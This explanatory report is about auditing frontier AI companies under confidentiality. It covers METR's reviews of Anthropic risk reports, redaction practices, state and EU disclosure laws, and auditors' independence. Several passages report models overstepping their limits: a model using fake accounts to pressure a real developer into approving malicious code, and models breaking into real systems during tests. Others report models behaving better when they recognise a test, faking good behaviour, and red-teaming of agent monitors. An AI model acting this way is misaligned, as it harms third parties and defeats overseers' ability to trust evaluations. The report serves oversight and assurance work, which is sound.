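Managed access is harder to apply to AI. A chemical inspector can test for nerve agent without seeing a company's computer screens, so a shroud often hides the secret and leaves the evidence. A model's weights are often both the secret and the evidence, so covering them would hide both. An inspector who sees training code may also remember a valuable idea. Harack argues that software has an advantage over a human inspector, because both sides can check in advance what a program will keep and send out. They would still have to trust the machine that runs the program, as they do with an information barrier.

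Daley warns that even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory trains new models or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring data. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

Better technology cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were for cases where instruments could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which fear of spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for more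 access.

Joint technical work before negotiations could narrow such a dispute. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley recommends similar trials for AI, but in much shorter cycles because the technology changes quickly. Both sides would measure what each method detects and what information it leaks.

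## How AI companies are audited under confidentiality

AI companies have so far let a few outsiders they trust look at their secrets and publish a judgement, which is a simpler arrangement than managed access or a neutral data centre. Much of the public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. It has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough to use.

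For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) read drafts of the report with and without redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and the review. A reviewer under such an arrangement can therefore improve a report as well as judge it.

### Five hidden passages

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of *sabotage* by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers were given five passages redacted from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

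Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, though it noted that one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

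That verdict covers only what Anthropic wrote and then blacked out. The company also told the reviewers things that never appeared in the report, and they did not assess whether it should have included them. Some of this information changed their view:

- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed on 4 per cent of them. People then checked the unscanned tasks, which largely reassured the reviewers.
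- Details of how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5 persuaded them that the older model's good behaviour was weak evidence about the newer one.
- A test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, and the model was probably worse at this than reported. The reviewers worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undiscovered errors in other experiments.

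METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but not with all the reasoning behind it. It rated four claims that supported the conclusion:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
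| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 is too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to get past the safeguards easily | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim provides little assurance without the third, because tests could also find nothing wrong with a model that can hide its goals. The reviewers worried most that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them. They also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, which the reviewers thought could miss dangerous new abilities.

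They added that they were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, finding that its section on automated AI research did not adequately support the conclusion. The section also relied on unpublished evidence, and in an updated review METR (2026) again did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

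### When the reviewer cannot show the evidence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's examination, in the autumn of 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the staff.

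METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. The public version lists the kinds of evidence they saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore cannot check how the published verdict follows from the evidence.

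Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version.

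The agreement did allow METR to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. An earlier agreement, for a review published in October, let Anthropic veto publication altogether, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be disproportionately favorable.

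A reviewer with access to the private text can also compare it with the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version of its August 2026 report. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

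The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it would probably have passed a check for correctness, but a reader could still have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

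### Reviews of other developers

Other companies have allowed similar reviews, though usually narrower ones. METR's published report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote that the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review by OpenAI was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

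In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Because the same reviewers examined all four rivals, they could make comparisons that none of the companies could have made alone.

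Reviewers can also try to defeat a safeguard instead of reading about it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. These exercises are good evidence of flaws in the safeguards, but failed attacks would have been much weaker evidence that there were none.

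Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

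### What the law lets a company withhold

These reviews are voluntary, but the law requires some of the underlying safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

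New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stronger right of access for the state. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

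| | Who can see the full text | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No routine access for the state | 5 years |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | State officials on request, except where federal law requires redactions | While the model is in use, plus 5 years |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions | At least 10 years |

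Under the European code, an official can routinely compare the private version with the public one. In California, the company decides what counts as a trade secret, and usually nobody outside it can tell whether its stated reason for a redaction is true. The duty to keep the full text still has some value, because investigators could obtain it after an accident. But the required five years may be too short, as it would have been for South Africa's enrichment records.

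None of these rules puts government staff inside a company. The SAFE AI Act would do so in the United States, but the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic says that AI companies have separately pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

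### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send questions and read answers. With that access, they find only the failures that their questions happen to trigger. With "white-box" access to the weights, they can calculate which changes to a question are most likely to produce a harmful answer. They can also train the model further to test whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

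The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and the company's own test results. An auditor who sees these can focus on the most likely faults.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors (2026), proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The Decoder describes Level 1 as roughly the practice of early 2026, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between states. Brundage founded AVERI, which later took part in the sealed test of Gemini.

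Higher levels have to deal with what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and a company could deceive AI auditors in a similar way. Brundage also wants audits to cover the whole organisation instead of single models, since testing one model reveals little about how the company uses its other models or responds to warnings.

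In METR's autumn assessment, the reviewers saw scores for unreleased models and spoke to the researchers who built them, but neither asked for nor received access to try the models, according to Brinsa. They were therefore well placed to judge the company's records but could not test whether the models matched them.

Preparing for an audit can also expose faults. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth case there, so its first declaration had been correct but incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

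### Leaks, cost and dependence

Every auditor with deep access is another place secrets can leak from. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. An auditor that serves several rivals is an especially attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

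Sealed hardware can protect a test set or a file of weights, but not what an auditor remembers from an interview. Anthropic's redactions limit what the public version reveals to competitors, but they don't prevent the auditor from leaking information.

The direct cost seems manageable for companies of this size. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person, plus the time of the company's staff. Finding enough qualified people may be harder. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, while AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder.

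The most serious objection concerns the auditors' independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to the company, including personal relationships that would disqualify an accountant from an audit. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

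METR's disclosures support part of this criticism. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. One member of the autumn team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

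Midway through that assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that the company was suppressing a bad result. But the company was able to narrow the audit while it was under way.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. It does accept access and free use of models. It has also published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's reasoning, redactions and monitoring. Its funding and published criticism make it less likely that Anthropic controls METR outright, but outsiders cannot know whether a reviewer softened some criticisms or never raised them.

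If auditors had a legal right of access, they would not have to fear losing it. Even then, many of the people with the expertise to judge such evidence would have worked for the companies or might want to.

### When a true score misleads

Even with deeper access, a verifier could not measure everything it wants to know. A proof or a sealed machine can establish that a committed model scored 97 per cent on a committed test, but nobody has a program that can check whether the model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about verifying and auditing is premature for this reason. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute.

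An accurate figure can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A zero-knowledge proof could show that this was the true average of their answers. But Brinsa points out that feeling 12 times more productive is different from improving the models 12 times faster. METR estimated that model improvement had sped up by a factor of about two. Coding gets much faster, for example, but an experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

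Choosing the formula that turns results into a score also involves judgement. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's test scores found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A proof could show that 1.9 follows from the committed scores and an agreed formula, but not that the formula is the right one.

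A test can also measure the right behaviour and still mislead if the model recognises it. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If it never recognised a test, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in similar situations. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other runs are informative:

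| Runs in which the model recognised the test | Informative runs | Misbehaviour rate that the verifier can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 900 | 100 | Above 3% |
| 990 | 10 | Above 26% |
| All | 0 | None |

The score is perfect in every row, and a proof of it would be equally valid in each. The verifier would need to know how often the model recognised the test, which is hard to measure. Researchers can look for remarks such as "this may be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. METR cites outside research in which Opus 4.6 continued to fake good behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

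Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published with the model in November, reports increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

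Newer models behaved better when tested, but the company and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. Both sides can accept every score and still disagree about the risk, because better training should also improve behavior for users, whereas an improvement caused by awareness may disappear outside the test.

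Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that believes nothing in a test is real may therefore behave better or worse there than it would in real use.

### What a reviewer notices and misses

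Human reviewers can judge whether a company ran the right test, which a proof of the score cannot show. In the review of Opus 4.6, METR's reviewers noticed that clean results depended on the model being unable to hide its goals, and that a staff survey was a poor way to establish a limit on its abilities. They could ask for more information and change their minds when they got it. They also weighed very different kinds of evidence, including the model's record in public use, without a scoring rule agreed in advance.

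However, the reviewer depends on what the company shows and may not know what else to ask for. Anthropic itself overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth break-in, so a reviewer who had seen only the company's first selection would have missed that break-in too. Interviews have a similar weakness, because employees can sincerely repeat a mistaken belief. The autumn reviewers did not all agree on their main estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

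A second team working separately from the same evidence could expose errors of judgement. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Redactions make tests hard to repeat, because only another team with the same access can try.

Cryptography could help with the parts of an audit that don't need judgement. METR's estimate relied heavily on records that Anthropic supplied. If a company made cryptographic commitments to its test results and computing logs as it produced them, each reviewer could confirm that it had received the original records, though not that they were complete.
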